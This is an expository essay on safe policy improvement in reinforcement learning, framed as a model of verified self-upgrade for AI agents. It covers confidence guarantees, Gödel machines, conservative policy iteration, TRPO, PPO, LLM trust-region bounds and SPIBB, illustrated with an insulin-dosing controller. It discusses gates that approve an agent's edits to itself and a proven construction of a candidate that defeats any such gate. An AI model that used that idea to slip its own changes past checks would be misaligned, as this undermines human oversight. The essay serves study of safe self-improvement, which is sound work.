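# Safe Policy Improvement Guarantees as a Model of Verified Self-Upgrade

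## What it means to accept only upgrades that do no worse

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The methods suit a common situation in which the program in use works tolerably well, a possible replacement looks better, and a bad replacement would be expensive or dangerous. A safe policy improvement method keeps the current program unless the data show, with a confidence that the user sets, that the replacement performs no worse.

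An agent that upgrades itself faces the same decision each time it proposes a change to its own code or settings. Safe policy improvement can therefore serve as a formal model of self-upgrade in small steps, with a check before each one. Some researchers now use it this way, though most of the methods' developers were solving a different problem.

### A dosing controller and its log

Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12*, takes the treatment of diabetes as an example and gives this formula for the size of an insulin injection:

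$$\text{injection} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target blood glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

The two denominators are settings that differ between patients. The correction factor (CF) is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and the carbohydrate ratio (CR) is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. With a reading of 180, a target of 100, a meal of 60 grams, a CF of 40 and a CR of 10, the controller injects 2 + 6 = 8 units. If CR were 8 instead, it would inject 9.5 units. Blood glucose stays high if the dose is too small and falls dangerously low if it is too large.

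In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation in which the controller must act, here the glucose reading and the meal. The action is the dose. After each dose, the controller receives a reward, a number that is high when glucose stays in the healthy range and low when it leaves it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The formula above gives a single dose for each state, so that dose has probability 1. A controller that varies its doses slightly at random spreads the probability over several doses. Each version of the controller is a different policy, including the versions before and after CR changes from 10 to 8.

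The return of a run adds up its rewards and gives later ones less weight:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Meals vary from week to week, so the return of any one run is partly luck. A policy's performance $J(\pi)$ is its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce. Nobody observes $J$ directly, so we need statistics to estimate it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, and the examples below do the same.

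Suppose the controller with CR 10 has run for a year and kept a log of every state, dose and reward. Learning a better policy from such a fixed log, without being able to try anything new, is called batch reinforcement learning. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) urge caution here because many deployed devices cannot be patched quickly, and in clinical tests or crop management a decision's outcome may take years to appear. A bad update can therefore stay in force for a long time.

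The log also holds plenty of evidence about doses near 8 units for the meal above but almost none about 12, so a candidate that injects 12 can look excellent by accident. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) argues that when the log covers few alternatives and the experts behind it made systematic errors, searching for the optimal policy risks producing one that does worse than the existing behaviour. It concludes that making well-supported changes to the existing behaviour is enough, and perhaps even preferable.

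### The guarantee

The incumbent is the version now in use, and a candidate is a proposed replacement for it. The baseline is the version that the candidate must not fall below. Often the baseline is simply the incumbent, but it can also be the original version from which a series of upgrades began. The guarantee then reads:

$$P\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{baseline}}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

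The tolerance $\zeta$ (zeta) is the largest loss that still counts as no worse. If the baseline has a performance of 0.70 and $\zeta$ is 0.02, the new controller's performance may be as low as 0.68. The error probability $\delta$ (delta) is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 means 95% confidence is required. Laroche and colleagues use the formula with both symbols. Thomas and colleagues need only $\delta$, because their user sets a minimum performance directly, which can already include some tolerance.

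Thomas and colleagues define the probability over the logs that could be collected. If a hundred clinics each collected their own log and ran the same method with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most five would install a controller that performs below the minimum. Once a particular clinic has its log, its new controller either meets the minimum or does not, and Thomas and colleagues state explicitly that calling a policy safe describes a belief about it given the data, not a property of the policy. Laroche and colleagues instead treat the log as fixed and the environment as uncertain. Their probability is the probability, given that log, that the environment is one in which the new policy performs well enough.

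When the evidence is too thin, the method of Thomas and colleagues returns "no solution found", which never counts as an error. Suppose that all hundred clinics have bad candidates, and the method rejects about ninety-five of them and accepts the other five. The guarantee holds, yet every installed upgrade is bad. So $\delta$ limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong, not the share of accepted upgrades that are bad. These two quantities differ most when good candidates are rare. A method that rejects every candidate also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee alone cannot show that a method is useful.

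### The Gödel machine

The strictest acceptance rule for self-upgrade requires a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink, who was building such a machine at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, gives a simple picture of it as two programs running side by side. Solver does the ordinary work, such as dosing, and Searcher looks for beneficial changes to Solver and to itself.

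Searcher begins with axioms, statements that it may take as true. They describe the hardware, the initial code (Searcher included), the rewards, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. From these it generates pairs, each made up of a piece of rewriting code and an attempted proof. The proof has to arrive at what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

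$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep running the present code})$$

As soon as the machine proves the target theorem, it runs the rewriting code. The right-hand side includes more than the present behaviour, because the present code would keep searching and might find something better later, and a rewrite has to beat that prospect too. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with $\ge$ in place of $>$, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This is the safe policy improvement guarantee with $\zeta$ and $\delta$ both at zero, except that the baseline also includes what the present code might find by continuing to search.

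Noise by itself does not rule such proofs out. Schmidhuber's reply to this common objection is that the axioms can include ordinary probability theory and that the utility is an expected value anyway. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept this reply but argue that the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. In the dosing controller example, proving that a CR of 8 beats a CR of 10 for a given patient would require true axioms about how that patient's body responds to insulin, and the clinic has only a year of scattered readings. Proofs are easier when the effects of a change stay inside the machine. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible downside, and he expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones.

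A Gödel machine must pass over any improvement it cannot prove beneficial, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that the rules by which an agent reasons about its successors are hard to get right. Rules that are too strong lead to inconsistency and may let the agent approve plainly bad changes, while rules that are too weak prevent it from approving even obviously good ones. In the interview with MIRI, Steunebrink named Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as a possible hurdle for his machine.

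*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit that applies to any automatic gate, whether it works by proof or by test. For any gate that always halts with a yes or a no, one can build a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong about that candidate whichever answer it gives. Randomizing the gate does not help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on good and bad candidates alike.

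Any acceptance rule for arbitrary programs therefore has to give something up. The Gödel machine rejects improvements that it cannot prove. Safe policy improvement also rejects many real improvements, tolerates a probability $\delta$ of accepting a bad candidate, and judges performance over runs of limited length. In return, it can work from readings instead of axioms. It also rarely has to evaluate anything like the contrary candidate, at least in its usual applications. A dosing formula with two settings, for example, is too simple to contain a copy of the gate.

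### From policies to agent versions

The acceptance test usually relies on a lower confidence bound, a number computed from data so that it falls below the true performance with a stated probability.

| Self-upgrading agent | Safe policy improvement | Dosing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Version in use | Incumbent policy | CF 40, CR 10 |
| Proposed upgrade | Candidate policy | CF 40, CR 8 |
| Verifier | Acceptance test | A check that the lower confidence bound for the new settings reaches 0.68 |
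| Evidence | Logged runs of earlier versions, or fresh trials of the candidate | The year's log, or a supervised trial |
| Decision not to change | "No solution found" | The old settings stay |

Recent work on statistical self-improvement draws this comparison explicitly. Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate, describe the process in terms of incumbent, candidate and gate, and name Thomas and colleagues among their foundations. Their gate requires slightly more than doing no worse, since it accepts a candidate only on evidence of a strict gain. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed an agent around a frozen language model that can edit its own prompts and tools only through such a gate. The gate declines an edit with "no solution found", a response borrowed from Thomas and colleagues. Cai, Zhang and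 colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, judge successive versions of an agent by expected reward over all the tasks its users bring, which is the same quantity as $J$.

Most of the older reinforcement-learning papers do not make this comparison. Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on a gridworld, the standard problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, and digital marketing data. In such work an engineer upgrades the policy, which plays no part in its own replacement. Applying the theorems to self-upgrade is therefore an interpretation, and it is only as good as the match between the columns of the table.

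The analogy is weakest in how candidates are produced. The coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) modify their own code, and each new version is scored on a coding benchmark, whereas a dosing controller does not write its successor. Because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, a higher benchmark score is also some evidence that the next rewrite will be better. A good result for CR 8 gives no such evidence about the next candidate. Wu and colleagues sharply distinguish a certificate for one trained model from a certificate for the training procedure that produced it. It seems right to keep that distinction, so anyone who wants assurance about the upgrading process has to test the process.

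### No worse on average, in every state, or ever

The formula guarantees only that the new version will do no worse on average. Brunskill compares two policies. One earns 999 or 1,000 with equal probability, an average of 999.5. The other earns a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, an average of about 1,000. Switching from the first to the second satisfies the guarantee even with $\zeta = 0$, although almost every run afterwards will earn nothing.

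A stronger demand is that an upgrade do no worse in every state, which means its expected return must be at least as high as before from each state, not just from the usual starting point. A candidate that meets this demand also does no worse on average, whatever mix of states it starts from, but a candidate can do no worse on average and still do worse from some states. Cai and colleagues build their theory around this difference. Suppose an agent fails on 30% of its tasks, and an upgrade raises its mean reward on those by 0.4 but lowers it by 0.1 on the other 70%. The overall change is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.05, so the upgrade passes a test of the average even though most tasks go worse. Similarly, a new CR could help at large meals and hurt at small ones.

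A promise of no harm at all would be absolute, whereas the other two are relative to the incumbent. If the incumbent lets a patient's glucose fall dangerously low twice a month, a candidate that does so equally often is no worse in any state, but the patient is still in danger. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses in the tail, meaning rare and very bad outcomes that barely change an average. This is a serious omission for a medical device, and users who care about such outcomes have to add their own requirements.

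Even a guarantee about average performance has drawbacks. Thomas and colleagues concede that their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before they produce an improvement, so an agent that waits for sufficient evidence at every step may improve slowly. The Gödel machine compares a rewrite with everything its search might still find, whereas a safe policy improvement test compares the candidate only with the baseline. An agent that accepts only small changes that pass such a test could settle in a local optimum, a version that no permitted change improves although a better version exists. How much does the guarantee slow improvement, and does a long series of safe steps end in a local optimum?

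## Limiting how far each change may go

An agent can lower the risk of a bad upgrade by keeping each upgrade small. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how small a change to a policy must be to guarantee an improvement. They started from three questions about any method that improves a policy step by step: whether some measure of performance improves at every step, how hard it is to verify that a particular step improves it, and what level of performance the method reaches after a reasonable number of steps. In their view, none of these questions had a satisfactory answer for the standard methods of the time.

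### Why the best-looking policy can be worse

One of those methods, policy iteration, computes the value $V_\pi(s)$ of each state, which is the expected return from that state onwards if the incumbent $\pi$ stays in use. It then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action in each state that has the highest expected return if $\pi$ is followed afterwards. If the values are exact, no switch lowers performance.

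A learner that works from a year's log has only estimates. Suppose each estimated value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The learner may overrate the action it switches to by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and underrate the incumbent's action by the same amount, so one greedy choice can cost up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The new policy can repeat the mistake at every later step, and the discounted weights of those steps, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The greedy policy $\pi'$ therefore satisfies only

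$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by $1-\gamma$, which keeps values between 0 and $R$, the largest reward for a single step. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and an error of 0.01, the permitted loss is 0.38. A dosing controller with a performance of 0.70 could drop to 0.32 after an update that looked like an improvement in every state. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Policy Iteration* that, in practice, performance usually rises quickly over the first few iterations, then stalls or oscillates.

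The main alternative, the policy gradient method, adjusts the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises performance. Small enough adjustments do improve the policy, but Kakade and Langford showed that finding the direction can take an impractical number of runs when the current policy rarely reaches the states that matter.

### Conservative policy iteration

Their own method relies on a quantity called the advantage. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the incumbent afterwards. The advantage of the action is

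$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

A patient's current state might have a value of 0.70. If injecting 9.5 units now and then returning to the old settings would give 0.71, the larger dose has an advantage of 0.01. The incumbent's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state.

The policy advantage of a candidate $\pi'$ is the average advantage of its actions over the states that the incumbent visits:

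$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states under the incumbent, with later visits counting for less. Runs of the incumbent are enough to estimate $\mathbb{A}$, so nobody has to deploy the candidate first. The true change in performance has almost the same form:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

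The only difference inside the average is that $d_{\pi'}$ has replaced $d_\pi$, and this causes the whole problem. A CR of 8 gives larger doses than a CR of 10, which lead to lower glucose readings. Another large dose may do harm at those readings, even though a CR of 8 may look good at the readings that a CR of 10 produces.

Conservative policy iteration keeps the two distributions close by blending a little of the candidate into the incumbent:

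$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

At each decision the blended policy draws its action from the candidate with probability $\alpha$, the mixing weight. Until the first such draw, it visits the same states with the same probabilities as the incumbent, and the policy advantage predicts the gain correctly. By time $t$, at least one draw has occurred with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, and from then on the proof assumes the worst about which states the agent is in. An unfavourable state does damage only if the policy draws from the candidate again there. The damage therefore takes two draws, and for small $\alpha$ it grows as $\alpha^2$, while the gain grows as $\alpha$. Adding up over all time steps gives

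$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

In this bound $\varepsilon$ is the size of the candidate's largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any single state, rather than an estimation error as before. Since $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as $\mathbb{A}$, the bound never certifies a complete switch ($\alpha = 1$) when $\gamma$ is above one half. Kakade and Langford report that for every $\alpha$ there is a two-state problem in which the bound holds with equality, so a better derivation could not tighten it.

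Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, so they replace it with its largest possible value, $R$, and simplify the bound to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The best choice of mixing weight is then $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$, which guarantees a gain of $\mathbb{A}^2/(8R)$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a candidate whose policy advantage is 0.1, the mixing weight is 0.05 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.00125, so the new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 800. The first-order gain is 0.0025, and subtracting the penalty halves it to a guaranteed gain of 0.00125, which equals the mixing weight only by coincidence. A controller at 0.70 would improve to at least 0.70125.

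The full algorithm includes a check before each update. Some learning method proposes a candidate, and the algorithm runs trials to estimate the policy advantage. For instance, with a threshold of 0.03, it estimates the advantage to within 0.01, stops if the estimate is below 0.02, and otherwise subtracts 0.01 before computing $\alpha$. An estimate of 0.11 thus leads to the step in the example above. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run, every update improves performance, and the number of updates before the algorithm stops does not depend on the number of states. This is safe policy improvement with the incumbent as baseline and a tolerance of zero. However, the improvement is in performance from a restart distribution, a distribution of starting states that the researcher chooses, and performance from the ordinary starting distribution can still fall if it differs from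 the restart distribution.

The method is an unusual model of self-upgrade because it never retires a version. Each upgrade keeps the old version alongside the new one, and a random draw decides which one acts. After a hundred upgrades, the agent may be a mixture of 101 versions.

### Larger steps from better measurements

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright (2016) observe in *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* that the recommended $\alpha$ makes progress very slow, and that users often need a much larger $\alpha$, which has no guarantee. Much of the caution comes from assuming the worst possible values for unknown quantities. Safe policy iteration, which Pirotta and colleagues introduced in 2013 and Metelli and colleagues later refined, measures two of these quantities instead.

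One is the distance $d$ between candidate and incumbent. For each state, add up the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and then average over the states that the incumbent visits. The other is the spread $w$, the difference between the candidate's highest and lowest expected advantage across states. On Kakade and Langford's scale, the mixing weight and the guaranteed gain become

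$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\, d\, w}, \qquad \text{gain} \ge \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{2\gamma\, d\, w}$$

as long as this $\alpha$ does not exceed 1. Suppose the candidate from the example above changes the dose in half of the visited states, with an advantage of 0.2 in each of them and 0 elsewhere. Then $\mathbb{A}$ is again 0.1, $d$ is 1 and $w$ is 0.2, and both the mixing weight and the guaranteed gain come to about 0.026. That is 21 times as much as before for the same candidate. The formula also changes which candidate is worth proposing. The greedy policy has the largest advantage, but one that lies closer to the incumbent may have a larger guaranteed gain.

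Metelli and colleagues also give each state its own mixing weight and set it to zero wherever the candidate's expected advantage is negative. With exact values, the resulting policy does no worse than the current one from any state, but the caution would be unnecessary because plain policy iteration already has that property. With estimated values, the method may set the weight to zero in the wrong states.

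Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also change the policy more in states where the actions differ more in value. Their guaranteed gain depends on the average of the squared differences, whereas the gain in conservative policy iteration depends on the square of an average. If the actions differ by 1 in a tenth of the states and not at all in the rest, the average of the squares is 0.1 and the square of the average is 0.01. On a chain of 50 states with two rewarding positions, their method found an optimal policy in fewer than ten iterations. The guarantee holds only if the estimation error is smaller than the predicted gain, and it guarantees no gain when the starting policy always takes the same action in the same state. The dosing formula is such a policy, so a clinic would first have to randomize the doses a little.

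### Trust region policy optimization

Blended policies are awkward when the policy is a neural network, because each blend has to keep all the earlier networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy by replacing $\alpha$ with a measure of how far the action probabilities move. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the incumbent injects 8 units with probability 0.9 and 9.5 units with probability 0.1, and the new policy changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. With shared random draws, the two policies would then choose different doses one time in ten. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is about 0.037 for the same change. It is never less than twice the square of the total variation, so a limit on KL also limits total variation. The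 bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The surrogate $L$ is the old performance plus the gain the new policy would bring if it visited the same states as the old one. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and returns are again discounted sums without the factor $1-\gamma$. If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals the old performance, so its maximum is at least that high. The true performance of the maximizing policy is at least as high as this maximum. Repeating the step therefore never makes the policy worse, provided that the advantages are exact.

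With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600$\varepsilon$. Schulman and colleagues let the KL divergence go up to 0.01 in their experiments, where the penalty would be 396$\varepsilon$, more than any possible gain. At that KL, the total variation is at most 0.071, so the expected advantage in a state is at most 2 × 0.071 × $\varepsilon$. The discounted visits to all states add up to 100, so the predicted gain is at most 14$\varepsilon$, 28 times smaller than the penalty. The penalty shrinks in proportion to the KL divergence, while the possible gain shrinks only with its square root, so the two become equal at a KL of 0.01/28², or about 0.000013. A step with a guaranteed gain must therefore be almost 800 times smaller in KL than the steps in the experiments, even under ideal conditions.

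Schulman and colleagues concede that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate within a trust region, which is set by a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, because enforcing it in every state is impractical. TRPO also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

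In simulation, TRPO learned to balance a pole and to make robots swim, hop and walk. A version with a fixed penalty instead of the fixed limit never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues found experimentally, but did not prove, that TRPO tends to improve monotonically. They could compare limiting the average change with limiting the maximum change only on the pole task, where the version with the maximum limit learned somewhat more slowly.

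An average limit leaves rare states unprotected. If one state makes up 1% of visits, a KL divergence of 1 there and none anywhere else still averages 0.01. The new controller could thus treat an unusually low glucose reading in a completely different way and stay inside the trust region. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) did derive a worst-case result for the average limit, which I write here with $\kappa$ for the limit:

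$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. At $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted loss is 1,400$\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, so the result is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07.

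### What PPO keeps and what it drops

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and several coauthors published in 2017, is cheaper to compute. For each action in the data, PPO takes the ratio $r$ of its new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range (other widths are possible). If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% earns nothing further. PPO keeps TRPO's surrogate and the aim of staying near the old policy, but it drops the explicit limit on divergence.

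Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not pull it back. Because all actions share the network's parameters, an update that helps one action can push the ratio of another far outside the clipping range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that an update can overshoot the range by any amount. It also cites a separate theory, mirror learning, which guarantees monotonic improvement for the clipped objective. That guarantee assumes an idealized update that solves the clipped problem exactly, whereas PPO takes a few noisy gradient steps. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) adds a term that pulls the policy back by penalizing further movement once the KL divergence exceeds its limit.

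A trust region could still arise in practice. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that if the ratios stay between 0.5 and 2, there is a useful limit on the total variation, which the improvement theorem depends on. However, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that agents trained with PPO to control a simulated humanoid consistently broke the ratio limit that PPO's objective is built around, though their average KL divergence stayed small. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed the clipping and still measured a small average KL divergence on all eight simulated control tasks, which it attributes to a small learning rate. Small optimizer steps therefore seem to be responsible for much of what is usually credited to clipping. They keep the average change small, but the theorem needs a limit in every state, and none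 of these measurements establishes one.

### Long responses from language models

PPO and its variants are now standard for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the model usually receives a single reward at the end. There is no discounting, so the response length, $T$ tokens, plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

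Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the improvement bound to this setting:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge G - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

$G$ is the predicted gain, $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest total variation at any token. The predicted gain cannot exceed $2\xi T D$, so the right-hand side can be positive only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a response of $T = 4{,}096$ tokens, this is about 0.00024. If two versions differed by that amount at every token and shared their random draws, they would diverge about once per response.

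PPO allows far larger changes. In an example by Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clipping range, yet the total variation is at least 0.19. Raising a rare token from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, and PPO clips this change even though it moves very little probability. Their method, DPPO, measures the divergence directly and trained more stably than the clipping methods in their experiments. The penalty in their bound is $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the total variation over all tokens, and does not grow as $T^2$. The predicted gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so the bound can limit a loss but never certify an improvement.

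In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each. The classical bound allows the predicted gain to be wrong by 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. Even at 100 tokens, the same formula gives 0.99. Li and colleagues derived several tighter bounds, and in their example the best of them allows an error of 8.2, or 4.1 if one also measures total variation. They call this result non-vacuous, but an update would need a predicted gain of more than 4.1 to be certified, and no real gain can exceed 1. The bound is smaller when the changes fall on only a few tokens, so it may certify some updates of that kind.

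The tighter bounds also assume that the KL limit holds in every context the model could reach, which nobody can verify from a sample of responses. Li and colleagues discard any response in which a token exceeds the limit, but they note that a low discard rate is only evidence for the assumption, not proof. They also give a bound that doesn't need the assumption but subtracts the discard rate from the guaranteed gain. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses. At that minimum, the subtraction alone lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3, where the maximum reward is 1.

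In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose CPPO, a method that sets stricter limits on early tokens because a change there affects everything written after it. CPPO also caps the average change up to each point in the response. If the cap is half the limit for a single token, the penalty halves. With 4,096 tokens and a limit of 0.005 on total variation, it falls from 839 to 419, but it still grows as $T(T-1)$. On problems from a mathematics competition, CPPO achieved the best average scores of the methods compared at several model sizes.

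*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) instead treats the whole response as a single action. This removes the factor $T(T-1)$ from the formula, but the KL divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 4,096 tokens at 0.0001 each already give 0.41. The bound also uses the divergence at the worst prompt, while the algorithm limits an average instead, as TRPO did in 2015. For long responses, these theorems therefore mainly help identify risky changes, and the evidence that the training works comes from test scores.

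### Guarantees that leave the step free

Since a limit tight enough for a guarantee leaves so little room, some researchers leave the size of the step alone and change how the learner evaluates policies. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, deal with function approximation, in which a formula or neural network estimates values because there are too many states to list. Approximation breaks the guarantee of ordinary policy iteration, as the loss of 0.38 illustrated. Their method, reliable policy iteration, keeps the greedy switch but accepts only value estimates $f$ that satisfy

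$$T_\pi f \ge f \ge f_{\text{previous}}$$

for every state and action. The operator $T_\pi$ takes the immediate reward and adds the discounted estimate for what follows under the current policy. An estimate that passes never promises more than the next reward and its own later estimates can support. Applying $T_\pi$ again and again can therefore only raise it, and the repetition converges to the true value, so $f$ must lie below the true value. Among the estimates that pass, the method picks the one farthest from the previous estimate, and the greedy policy for it satisfies the condition again in the next round.

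This lower bound never falls, but the policies themselves may temporarily get worse. For example, true performance may drop from 0.75 to 0.68 in the same step that raises the bound from 0.60 to 0.65. An agent upgraded this way therefore has no assurance that each version performs at least as well as the one before. The theorem also requires the condition to hold exactly for every state and action. The practical version learns from samples and replaces the condition with penalties, though its estimates did stay below the true returns in classical control tasks.

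Eshwar and colleagues argue that conservative policy iteration and TRPO need accurate values for every state and action. This is true of the theory behind TRPO, which assumes exact advantages, but it overstates what conservative policy iteration needs. Kakade and Langford's algorithm needs only an average, the policy advantage, which it measures in fresh trials.

Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, instead add a check to whatever update the learner already uses, including PPO's. After each update, they run both the old and the new policy several times and keep the new one only if its average return is at least as high. If both averages lie within 0.01 of the true values, an accepted update loses at most 0.02. Noise can also make the check reject a real improvement and leave the agent stuck, so two variants also try a policy whose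 parameters lie between the old and the new ones. Across eight simulated control tasks, the check made learning up to 1.5 times faster in some set-ups. However, the theoretical guarantee requires many runs. For 100 updates with returns between 0 and 1, an accuracy of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.05, their formula requires about 41,500 runs of each policy at every update.

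## Keeping the old behaviour where evidence is thin

The step limits in the previous section take little account of how much data supports each change, although a log holds far more evidence about some choices than others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) explains why conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO suit a fixed log badly. If every update has to stay close to the original baseline, the learner is too cautious. If each update only has to stay close to the one before, repeated updates from the same log eventually produce the same policy as ordinary batch learning.

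Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, instead permits a change only where the log contains enough examples of the choice in question. Everywhere else the new policy copies the baseline. An upgrade can therefore take effect in some situations and not in others, whereas testing the candidate as a whole leads to accepting or refusing all of it.

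### Counting before changing

SPIBB first counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. It then builds a model of the environment from the same log. If an action led to a certain next state in 30 of 40 cases, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.75. The algorithm marks pairs with counts below a threshold, $N_{\min}$, as rare. Finally, it searches for the policy that performs best in the model, subject to a restriction on the rare pairs.

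The restriction comes in two versions. Under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, a rare action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. Under $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, a rare action may lose probability but not gain any. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single state that has four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB |
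|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

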